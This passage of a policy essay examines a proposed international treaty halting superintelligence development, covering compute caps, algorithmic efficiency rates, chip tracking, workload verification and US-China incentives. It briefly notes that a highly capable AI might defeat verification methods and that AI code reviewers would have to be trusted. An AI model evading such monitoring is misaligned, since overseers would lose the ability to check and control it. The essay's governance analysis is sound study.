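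Most people would notice little of the surveillance, because hardly anyone owns more than 16 H100s. Researchers would be much more exposed, but the draft offers them an unusual protection. Members must shelter whistleblowers and their families, and punishing a whistleblower would violate the agreement. This could help a researcher who managed to leave their country, but it would do less for one still in China or the United States, since both governments have a veto on the council.

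The agreement would limit researchers' freedom partly to protect everyone else's privacy. If research improved training methods until ordinary home computers could train dangerous systems, governments would have to monitor those computers too or let the agreement fail. Scher and colleagues do not know whether such monitoring would be possible, and they consider it morally undesirable in any case.

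### Starting the halt, and ending it

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign. They propose starting with measures that build trust and make AI development more transparent, and adding the restrictions later. Chip registration could also happen in stages. Countries might declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty days, and smaller ones after that. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give cheats more time to hide chips. The commentary in the book's text advises against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

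The halt would have no fixed end. Scher and colleagues would let political leaders demand solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power, as well as a long record of success in alignment research, before lifting it. They admit that a halt of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they would prepare for a long halt that leaders could shorten if the problem turned out to be easier.

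Countries might find it very hard to agree that the time had come to end the halt. Either the United States or China could veto a higher limit on training, and a country that expected to lose the race afterwards would have a good reason to use its veto, whatever the scientific evidence. The book's text has almost the opposite weakness. Any member could block a change to the treaty's purpose, but the council could raise the FLOP limit by a majority of those present and voting. Since a quorum is ten members, six countries could effectively end the halt.

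The evidence might also be hard to get because researchers may need to build a forbidden system to test it, a problem that Dean Ball also saw in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The agreement's article on research has no explicit exemption for alignment, and any new technique would need official approval before a laboratory could use it in a training run above 10²² FLOP. The technical body could grant exemptions, such as for safety evaluations, but would have to decide who receives them.

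Miotti proposes that the international agency study how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. This would give researchers a way to make progress, but the agency would be judging its own work. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt, which would at least let others check the results.

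Under the book's treaty text, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build a superintelligence. A government that wanted to resume developing superintelligence would have little reason to follow this procedure.

The halt could also end before anyone has solved alignment. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day suspect that a secret project is getting close to superintelligence. Those leaders would then have to choose between keeping the agreement, at the risk that the project succeeds, and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves.

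## How long could a cap on training compute hold back progress?

A halt could also fail even if everyone followed the rules, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute. Estimates of how quickly they do so vary widely. Depending on which estimate is right, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might keep new models behind the best models of mid-2025 for only a year and a half, or for more than a decade.

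### Why regulators count operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They propose limiting computing power instead because governments can count it. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. (He co-wrote the draft treaty and is not the Barnett who criticised MIRI's book.) The chips are expensive, and a few factories make virtually all the high-end ones. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for an international AI body, adds that a compute limit works for most AI designs, since they all need computation.

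There are two common ways to estimate the FLOP of a training run. The first is based on the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Each weight takes part in about six operations per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time.

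An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job achieves about half of that. Sixteen H100s would therefore take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give one week and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the chip work twice as fast. Their draft counts the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the total by changing the number format.

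| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval needed under Scher and colleagues' draft |
| 10²⁴ | Ban under the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Miotti |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU AI Act; pause under the Sanders and Casar bill |
| About 10²⁶ | GPT-5 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 |

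The EU's limit is already law. Developers may cross it, but they then have to assess and reduce the model's risks, among other duties. The figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the largest published estimate. Companies seldom disclose their training compute, so newer models may well have used more.

The figure for GPT-5 is rougher. It comes from a remark in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho writes that GPT-5, released only a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. So compute is an imprecise guide to ability even among models of the same age.

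### How fast would the cap erode?

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. Developers who obey a cap will then match a model trained with k times the capped compute after log k ÷ log r years. Grok 4 was trained with 500 times as much compute as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow, so if r is 3, capped models would match it in about 5.7 years.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others that uses models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. More weights and more data reduce the error towards a minimum of E. They treated better methods as extra weights and data that grew at a steady rate each year, and estimated the rates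 from real models. With updated data, the 95% interval around the threefold result runs from 1.5 to 64. The calculation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false.

No single test can measure AI progress for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything on it right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, on which a model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Ho's essay gives the resulting rate of progress as sixfold a year, although two other methods in the same study produced rates of tenfold and twentyfold.

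The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of twelve levels on an index of test scores, he measured how fast the compute needed to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025, using only models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median was 16-fold a year and his weighted average was about 60-fold. But the individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and for three of them he had only two models. A commenter took this spread as evidence that the method is unreliable. Scher replied that he did not trust the exact numbers either, but that most of them were well above threefold. Overall, he expected 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

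| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap of 10²⁴: years to match Grok 4 | Cap of 10²⁵: years to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Making the cap ten times lower adds about two years of delay at the slowest of these rates but only about half a year at the fastest. Ho's personal guess is a rate of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he admits that this guess could easily change. At the rates in that interval, a cap of 10²⁴ would hold back progress for between 1.6 and 9 years.

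Using Grok 4 as the reference point is also debatable. If GPT-5 was about as good with a fifth of the compute, the 5.7 years fall to 4.2. On the other hand, nobody has shown that models of that generation were dangerous enough to justify a halt. If the danger begins at ten times Grok 4's training compute, a cap of 10²⁴ would last nearly eight years at the threefold rate and three at the 16-fold rate.

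Scher's figures measure how quickly developers catch up to a level that somebody else has already reached with more compute. That suits the calculation in the table, but catching up is easier than going first, because developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the larger model's outputs. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could lawfully train new, larger models for them to copy. Capped developers might therefore quickly approach the level of the best models from before the halt, and then progress much more slowly.

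Governments could keep lowering the cap as methods improve, and Miotti's treaty would require its members to review the limit at least once a year. But they would also have to reduce the number of chips that people may own without monitoring. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 after two and a half years if methods improved threefold each year, or after one year if they improved 16-fold.

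### Would a cap slow the research too?

All these rates come from years when developers kept using more compute. If improvements in methods depended on that growth, a cap would slow them and hold back progress for longer than the table suggests.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that they did. The threefold rate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Ho's essay, it was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

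Projecting this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers alone improved efficiency about 350-fold. That switch and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data together accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers might even miss some improvements, because a method that works well only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment.

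The projection is bold. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the projection extends the results across about five orders of magnitude. The study also left out post-training and included no tests of its own on improvements in data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect of data by training small models on different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The overall gain was only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, new models trained under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost 14 years to match Grok 4. That estimate is probably too long. Patel and Han note that their models were too small to benefit from some innovations, and that many of the gains of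 the previous two years came from reinforcement learning, which they did not study.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is less encouraging. It lists 36 innovations in the training of two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the original experiments. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, half the number that the draft treaty would let people own without monitoring. Barnett therefore thinks a compute cap alone is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

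This count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so it understates the compute the research used. But researchers short of chips would learn to use them more carefully. Barnett adds that the number of operations needed for the more demanding innovations has grown about 2.5-fold each year. If this trend continues, a typical one will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research.

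The history of the transformer fits both findings. Its inventors used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100, but much of its advantage appeared only when other developers trained far larger models. A cap would leave people free to invent a successor, but it might keep them from noticing how good it was or from using it at the scale where it worked best. How much protection this gives depends on the level of the cap. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 75 times the scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, so developers would keep nearly all the gains from known methods and still have plenty of room to test new ones.

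AI systems could also speed up the research. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress without any large training runs. METR estimates that AI assistance has helped Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast, which suggests that this concern is no longer hypothetical. If algorithmic progress went twice as fast under a cap, every period in the table would be half as long. Ho is more sceptical about a runaway acceleration. He reasons that if many improvements depend on larger training runs, a shortage of compute would hold back automated researchers too. But he doesn't rule it out, partly because AI might find large gains in better data instead.

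### What a training cap leaves out

A developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem. Ho cites an estimate that the first "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, improved on difficult science and maths tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, so it would not limit this method directly. But each further improvement tends to require several times as much computation as the last. Barnett thinks using dangerous amounts of computation this way might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

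A cap on training compute would miss reinforcement learning only if the law defined training too narrowly. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built all its flagship models over 18 months, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them through further training. A cap on pre-training alone would have missed all of these improvements. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, and their limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models would block the largest runs, but smaller ones could still matter. Ho's essay cites a study in which individual improvements made after pre-training usually helped as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute.

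Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Developers usually count only the operations used to train the small model, so their totals omit the large model's contribution. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that better algorithms and distillation could let developers improve their models without crossing a legal threshold. Regulators could limit training on the outputs of powerful models, but anyone can download many such models. Distillation is limited, however, because it mostly passes on abilities that another model already has.

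Developers might also divide a large training run between many small sites. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s each, worth about $25 million together, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if the slow connections between them caused no delay. They would cause some, but researchers are working to reduce it. Reaching Grok 4's scale in a year would take about 2,000 such clusters, or $1 billion worth of chips, so this method is much more useful for slightly exceeding a cap than for matching the frontier. The draft treaty would count chips working together on one task as a single cluster, wherever they are. Barnett suggests also limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic.

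A new approach to AI could make the cap irrelevant. If somebody found a method that needed a thousandth of today's compute, inspectors might get no warning from the gradual trend, and governments could not undo the discovery. Barnett calls such a breakthrough speculative but almost impossible to reverse. No FLOP limit protects against it, because any limit low enough to stop an unknown method would also stop a great deal of ordinary computing.

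### The compute overhang

Ending a cap that had worked for years could be dangerous. By then, developers might have far more chips than they had been allowed to use for training, and ideas they had never tried at full scale. People call this a compute overhang. If the cap of 10²⁴ ended and a company could immediately train at Grok 4's scale, its next model could use 500 times as much compute as any new model allowed under the cap. The compute used to train notable models has historically grown about fourfold a year, so this would be more than four years of growth at once. The jump could be even larger if factories had kept making chips for running existing models.

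A jump like that would be particularly bad if developers learn alignment gradually, by working on successive models. They would go straight from systems they understood to much more capable ones, without intermediate models to learn from. Someone who believes this might reasonably prefer steady progress to a long pause followed by a jump.

Supporters of a cap can answer that the jump would probably only bring capabilities to about the level they would have reached years earlier without the cap. If researchers had used those years to solve alignment, a sudden advance might be less dangerous than a gradual one without a solution. Governments could also raise the limit in stages. If they tripled it every six months and studied the new models each time, the limit would take nearly three years to rise 500-fold.

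Another answer is to have fewer chips, and the council in Scher and colleagues' draft could limit production. They estimate that if countries dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against dismantling because people would lose the use of today's AI. Restrictions on research would also let fewer untested ideas accumulate, and ideas that had worked only in small experiments might at first fail in large ones.

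Governments can raise the limit in stages only while they are still cooperating. If the agreement collapsed, rivals would probably use every chip they had at once. Some might have prepared for this, since Barnett expects that governments could stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. Having fewer chips would still slow them down, but only if governments had limited chip production and found hidden stockpiles while the agreement lasted.

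## Could a violation be detected?

The chance of detecting a violation depends mostly on its size. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips would be hard to hide, but a hundred chips fit in a shipping container, and some forbidden research needs even fewer. Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement comply, involves four tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, checking what the declared chips are doing, and making sure that nobody carries out banned research. Governments could probably start tracking new chips fairly soon, but the other tasks would be much harder.

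### Finding the chips that already exist

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require everyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s to report it. Each government would compare these reports with the sales records of server builders and of chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and foreign inspectors would check samples of the records. This should expose many undeclared clusters, because even a classified government project has probably bought its chips from a company that recorded the sale. Governments could also pay owners to give up their chips, interview the technicians who install cooling equipment, and pose as buyers to catch black-market dealers.

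An appendix to the draft sets an ambitious timetable. Governments would start monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. The smallest could take two years. Starting with the largest makes sense because relatively few sites hold most of the world's chips.

Public information would not be enough to keep to this timetable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Governments could locate more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and governments can demand records that researchers never see. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

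Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a small building. A site with 1,000 has the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

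Electricity records have similar limits. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, so inspectors could plausibly visit them all. They would also have to visit other sites that use power steadily, such as cryptocurrency mines, and Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter. But there may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity.

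These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) also doubt that governments could reliably find rogue data centres, and recommend tracking the chips themselves.

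A challenge inspection would settle most suspicions about a large site, because anyone who walks into a data centre can see what it is. The 24 hours' notice in the draft treaty is too short to empty a large data centre but may be long enough to empty a small one. Inspectors would also need to know which sites to visit.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them, and TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, its government would have to shut it down.

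Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures technically sufficient today, since nobody could build a cutting-edge chip factory in secret. But they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's compliance. American inspectors would need access to the factories of the Chinese chip maker SMIC, for example, and China might not grant it.

Chips could also report their own location. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking mechanisms for advanced chips exported from the United States. Senators added a version to their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Tracking would help more against smugglers than against governments. Scher and colleagues note that current chips lack the necessary software, that owners could decline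 to install it, and that a determined state could probably defeat the tracking.

If governments managed to track every new chip, hidden stocks could not grow and would shrink as old chips broke. Governments would then have to find the existing chips only once.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, such as running an old model (inference). One method is to measure electricity use. During training, many chips repeat the same kind of step and then exchange their results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter, separate from the chips, that can detect this rhythm even if an operator hides the training among declared inference. It detected most long, disguised training runs within a day. The method worked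 against many kinds of disguise, but one made it less effective.

Most of the equipment is still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Amodo, the engineering firm that supplied the sensors, is building a trial system for a single rack of H200s, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The post also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo has an interest in making the field look promising. Much work remains to get from one rack to a data centre with 100,000 chips.

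A power meter also can't show what a model is working on. An old model that is designing a better training method might use electricity in much the same way as one that is answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, somebody has to examine the work itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to do this without showing the data to inspectors. Their report comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the method has three steps:

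1. While the chips are working, a security feature on the chip or a device on the network turns the data and programs into a short code. The code doesn't reveal the data, but different data would produce a different code.
2. The operator later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. If the codes match, the data is genuine.
3. A program that both sides have read in advance checks the data against the rules and reports only the result.

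An operator might also leave some work out of its declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, proposes using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the chips were busy for 100 hours and the declared jobs account for only 70, the operator would have to explain the other 30.

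Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Verification devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install. New features on the chips would take several years to spread, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both kinds of technology until researchers make substantial progress. Some progress has followed, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record network traffic.

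An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on cruder methods. Inspectors can count chips, watch them on camera and make sure that any they cannot check stay switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten think a complete shutdown would work as a last resort, because inspectors can cut the power to a whole site. So a total halt to AI computing would be much easier to verify than a treaty that lets people keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues, like most supporters of a ban on superintelligence, want people to be able to keep using it, which requires the technology that is not ready.

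### Looking for forbidden research

Research is harder to detect than a large training run because it can leave little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 possible methods, some of which would discourage forbidden research rather than detect it.

He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. Governments could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, or use search warrants to look for the notes and files that research usually produces. Governments could introduce most of these measures quickly. But Baker and colleagues note that nobody knows how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends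 on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Known AI companies would face closer supervision. Auditors could work there full-time, and researchers could submit their plans and papers for approval. Inspectors could test new models for improvements that nobody can explain. An AI system could read a company's code and alert a human only if it found something suspicious. Scher considers automated code review one of the best methods for declared organisations, but inspectors would have to be sure that the company had shown the AI all the relevant code. They would also have to trust the AI reviewer, even though the treaty would be based on the belief that nobody can reliably align AI.

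Scher also recommends checking approved training runs for unfamiliar methods. Suppose a secret team discovers a much better algorithm using a few chips. The team would probably want a large data centre to make full use of it, and inspectors who monitored all the large ones might recognise that the method was new. This could prevent the team from benefiting from its discovery even if nobody had noticed the research. The check would not work if the team had a large data centre of its own.

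Scher writes that many advances in AI need only a handful of chips, and he regards clusters of fewer than eight H100s as effectively undetectable. He expects criminal penalties to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and is unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban on research.

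Automating AI research would make a secret project harder to detect. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and a secret project that needed some of them would risk being reported. If AI systems could do the research, a project would need only chips and a few trusted people to run them. AI already does part of this work at Anthropic, so relying on human witnesses may be much less useful by the time a treaty takes effect. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections, but only on chips they had already found. Scher and Thiergart add that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

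### If 1% of the chips stayed hidden

If inspectors found 99% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, about 202,000 would stay hidden. That number is plausible, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. But many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial use, and the Chinese authorities could presumably find them if they wanted to.

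If each hidden chip matches an H100 running at a realistic 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together the chips would perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven and a half days.

This calculation assumes all the chips are in a single cluster, which would draw about 200 megawatts and be relatively easy to find. Dividing them among smaller sites would make them easier to hide, but each site would need more time.

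| H100s at one site | Power use | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | About 200 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 11.5 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | 7.6 months | 63 years |

Several sites could also share a training run, at some cost in speed.

The table shows why sceptics worry that dangerous AI may need less and less compute. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like an ordinary building from above, yet it could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three weeks, though it would take more than six years to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors can concentrate on large sites if the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but they will have to find small ones too if better methods bring it down to 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first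 part of verification to fail as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls.

Sceptics also point out that a state can protect a secret project by choosing the site, guarding it with soldiers and punishing anyone who talks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that foreign intelligence agencies may be unable to see what happens inside military facilities. The usual reply is that a cheating state would have to defeat several detection methods at once. Baker and colleagues count six largely independent ones, from chip features and network devices to interviews and espionage. This reply is more convincing about a company than about a government, which might control the electricity records, the building and the staff. But even a government could not rule out that a foreign spy or unhappy employee would reveal a project with 202,000 chips.

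Hidden chips would also shorten the breakout time of a country that abandoned the agreement, because it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks, perhaps before anyone noticed. But OpenAI used about that much compute for GPT-5, which was not a superintelligence. If a superintelligence took a hundred times as much, the same chips would need more than three years, and whistleblowers and spies would have far longer to expose the project. Preparation and failed attempts would add time in either case. However, the project could also immediately start using its hidden chips to run existing models as researchers.

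A government could break out openly instead, by expelling the inspectors and seizing the declared chips on its territory. Two million chips working together would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day. Other countries would notice at once but have hardly any time to respond. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to give them more:

- The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips.
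- Chips could stop working unless several countries regularly approved their use.
- Governments could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them.

The draft treaty requires none of these. Governments might not want their economies to depend on chips that a rival could turn off, but without at least one such measure, even perfect detection would give the other parties very little warning of an open breakout.

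### Would inspectors learn too much?

Governments might reject verification even if it worked, because inspectors could learn trade and military secrets. Companies would want to protect their model weights and training methods, and armies would want to hide almost anything they did with AI. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

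In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that computers could do much of the checking instead of people. Human inspectors may remember anything they see, but both sides can read a program beforehand to make sure it reveals only whether the operator has followed the rules. The same approach can protect the inspectors' secrets, such as the questions in a test of what a model knows about biological weapons. Those questions might contain dangerous information, and a company that saw them in advance could train its model to pass. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated an exchange in which each side kept its data private.

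The demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips support. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but admits that it may not be for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China. He proposes using the neutral data centre for these secrets, with much stronger security. But that remains a proposal, and a building that received sensitive data from both countries would be an extremely attractive target for spies.

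Military AI is the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors could visit a data centre without seeing any weapons. They also want researchers to explore whether inspectors could check and monitor containerised data centres that an army could then move to secret locations. This might reassure generals, but it could make undeclared chips harder to distinguish from legal ones.

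*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries, so Chinese and Western scholars are at least working on the subject together. If governments could not agree on a secure way to check the chips that do their most sensitive computing, they could still switch those chips off. Inspectors would then only need to count the chips and confirm that nobody was using them. A company might accept this for some of its chips, but an army that relied on AI probably would not.

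## Would the United States and China agree to a halt, and keep to it?

Both governments would first have to want a halt, so better inspections would not be enough. As of early December 2026, neither publicly supports one. People in Washington usually argue that a country that stops alone only gives its lead to a rival.

American companies have only a short lead over Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues put it at about six months in 2025, and Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap in hardware may be wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

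The estimates for models measure how long a follower needs to catch up. They don't measure how long it would take to build a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues call unclear. If the United States paused for a few months, it might lose its lead without that determining who builds superintelligence first. If it paused for several years, China would almost certainly move ahead unless China paused too.

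### The race as a game

A simple example with two countries shows how their incentives depend on the danger. In illustrative numbers, winning the race is worth 10 to a country, a joint halt 5, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100. If at least one country races, a catastrophe hits both with probability p. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

If one country halts, the other gets 5 by halting too. If it races instead, it gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, an average of 10 − 110p. Racing is therefore better only if p is below 5/110, or about 4.5%.

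If the other country races, halting gives an average of −100p, because the catastrophe may happen anyway. Racing gives 5(1 − p) − 100p, which is higher unless catastrophe is certain.

| Average payoff to one country (illustrative) | Risk of catastrophe 2% | Risk of catastrophe 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 5 | 5 |
| It races and the other halts | 7.8 | −1 |
| Both race | 2.9 | −5.5 |
| It halts and the other races | −2 | −10 |

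At a risk of 2%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up with 2.9 instead of the 5 they would get if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 10%, a country's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do, so it depends on how much it trusts the other to halt. It should halt if the chance that the other will actually halt is higher than (1 − p) ÷ 21p, where p is the risk. That threshold is 90% at a risk of 5%, 43% at 10%, and 14% at 25%, the top of Dario Amodei's range.

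Verification helps in both situations. In the game of trust, it can give each country confidence that the other is keeping to the halt. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has to make cheating worse than complying. If the other country discovers the cheating early and joins the race, the cheat gets 2.9 instead of 7.8. At a risk of 2%, cheating becomes worse than complying once the chance of early discovery is above 57%. Two governments that think the risk is small could therefore still keep to a halt, but they would need better inspections than two that think it is large.

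The results depend heavily on the values assumed. If winning is worth 50, racing against a country that has halted is the better choice as long as the risk is below 30%. If a government fears its rival's power so much that being beaten counts as −50, the trust it needs at a 10% risk rises from 43% to 82%. The leader also has less to gain from a halt than the follower. If the United States expected to win four races out of five, it would prefer an open race to a joint halt at any risk below about 2.8%, while China would prefer the halt at any level of risk.

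The example also assumes that the danger is the same whoever builds the superintelligence. An American official may think an American laboratory much less likely to lose control than a Chinese one, and a Chinese official may think the opposite. Two countries in a close race would also probably take fewer precautions than one country working alone. Real governments have to deal with companies, generals and voters who disagree about the risk, and with other countries that could join the race. But governments could halt for three months, watch each other and decide again, which makes cooperation easier than in the example, where each country makes a single final choice.

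### The American position

If the example is roughly right, the prospects for a halt depend heavily on how large a risk the leaders see. Donald Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*. He also expects AI to do more for economic growth than oil or the internet, and a leader who believes both things has strong reason to race.

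Trump repeated his opposition to restrictions in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI in general. He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it.

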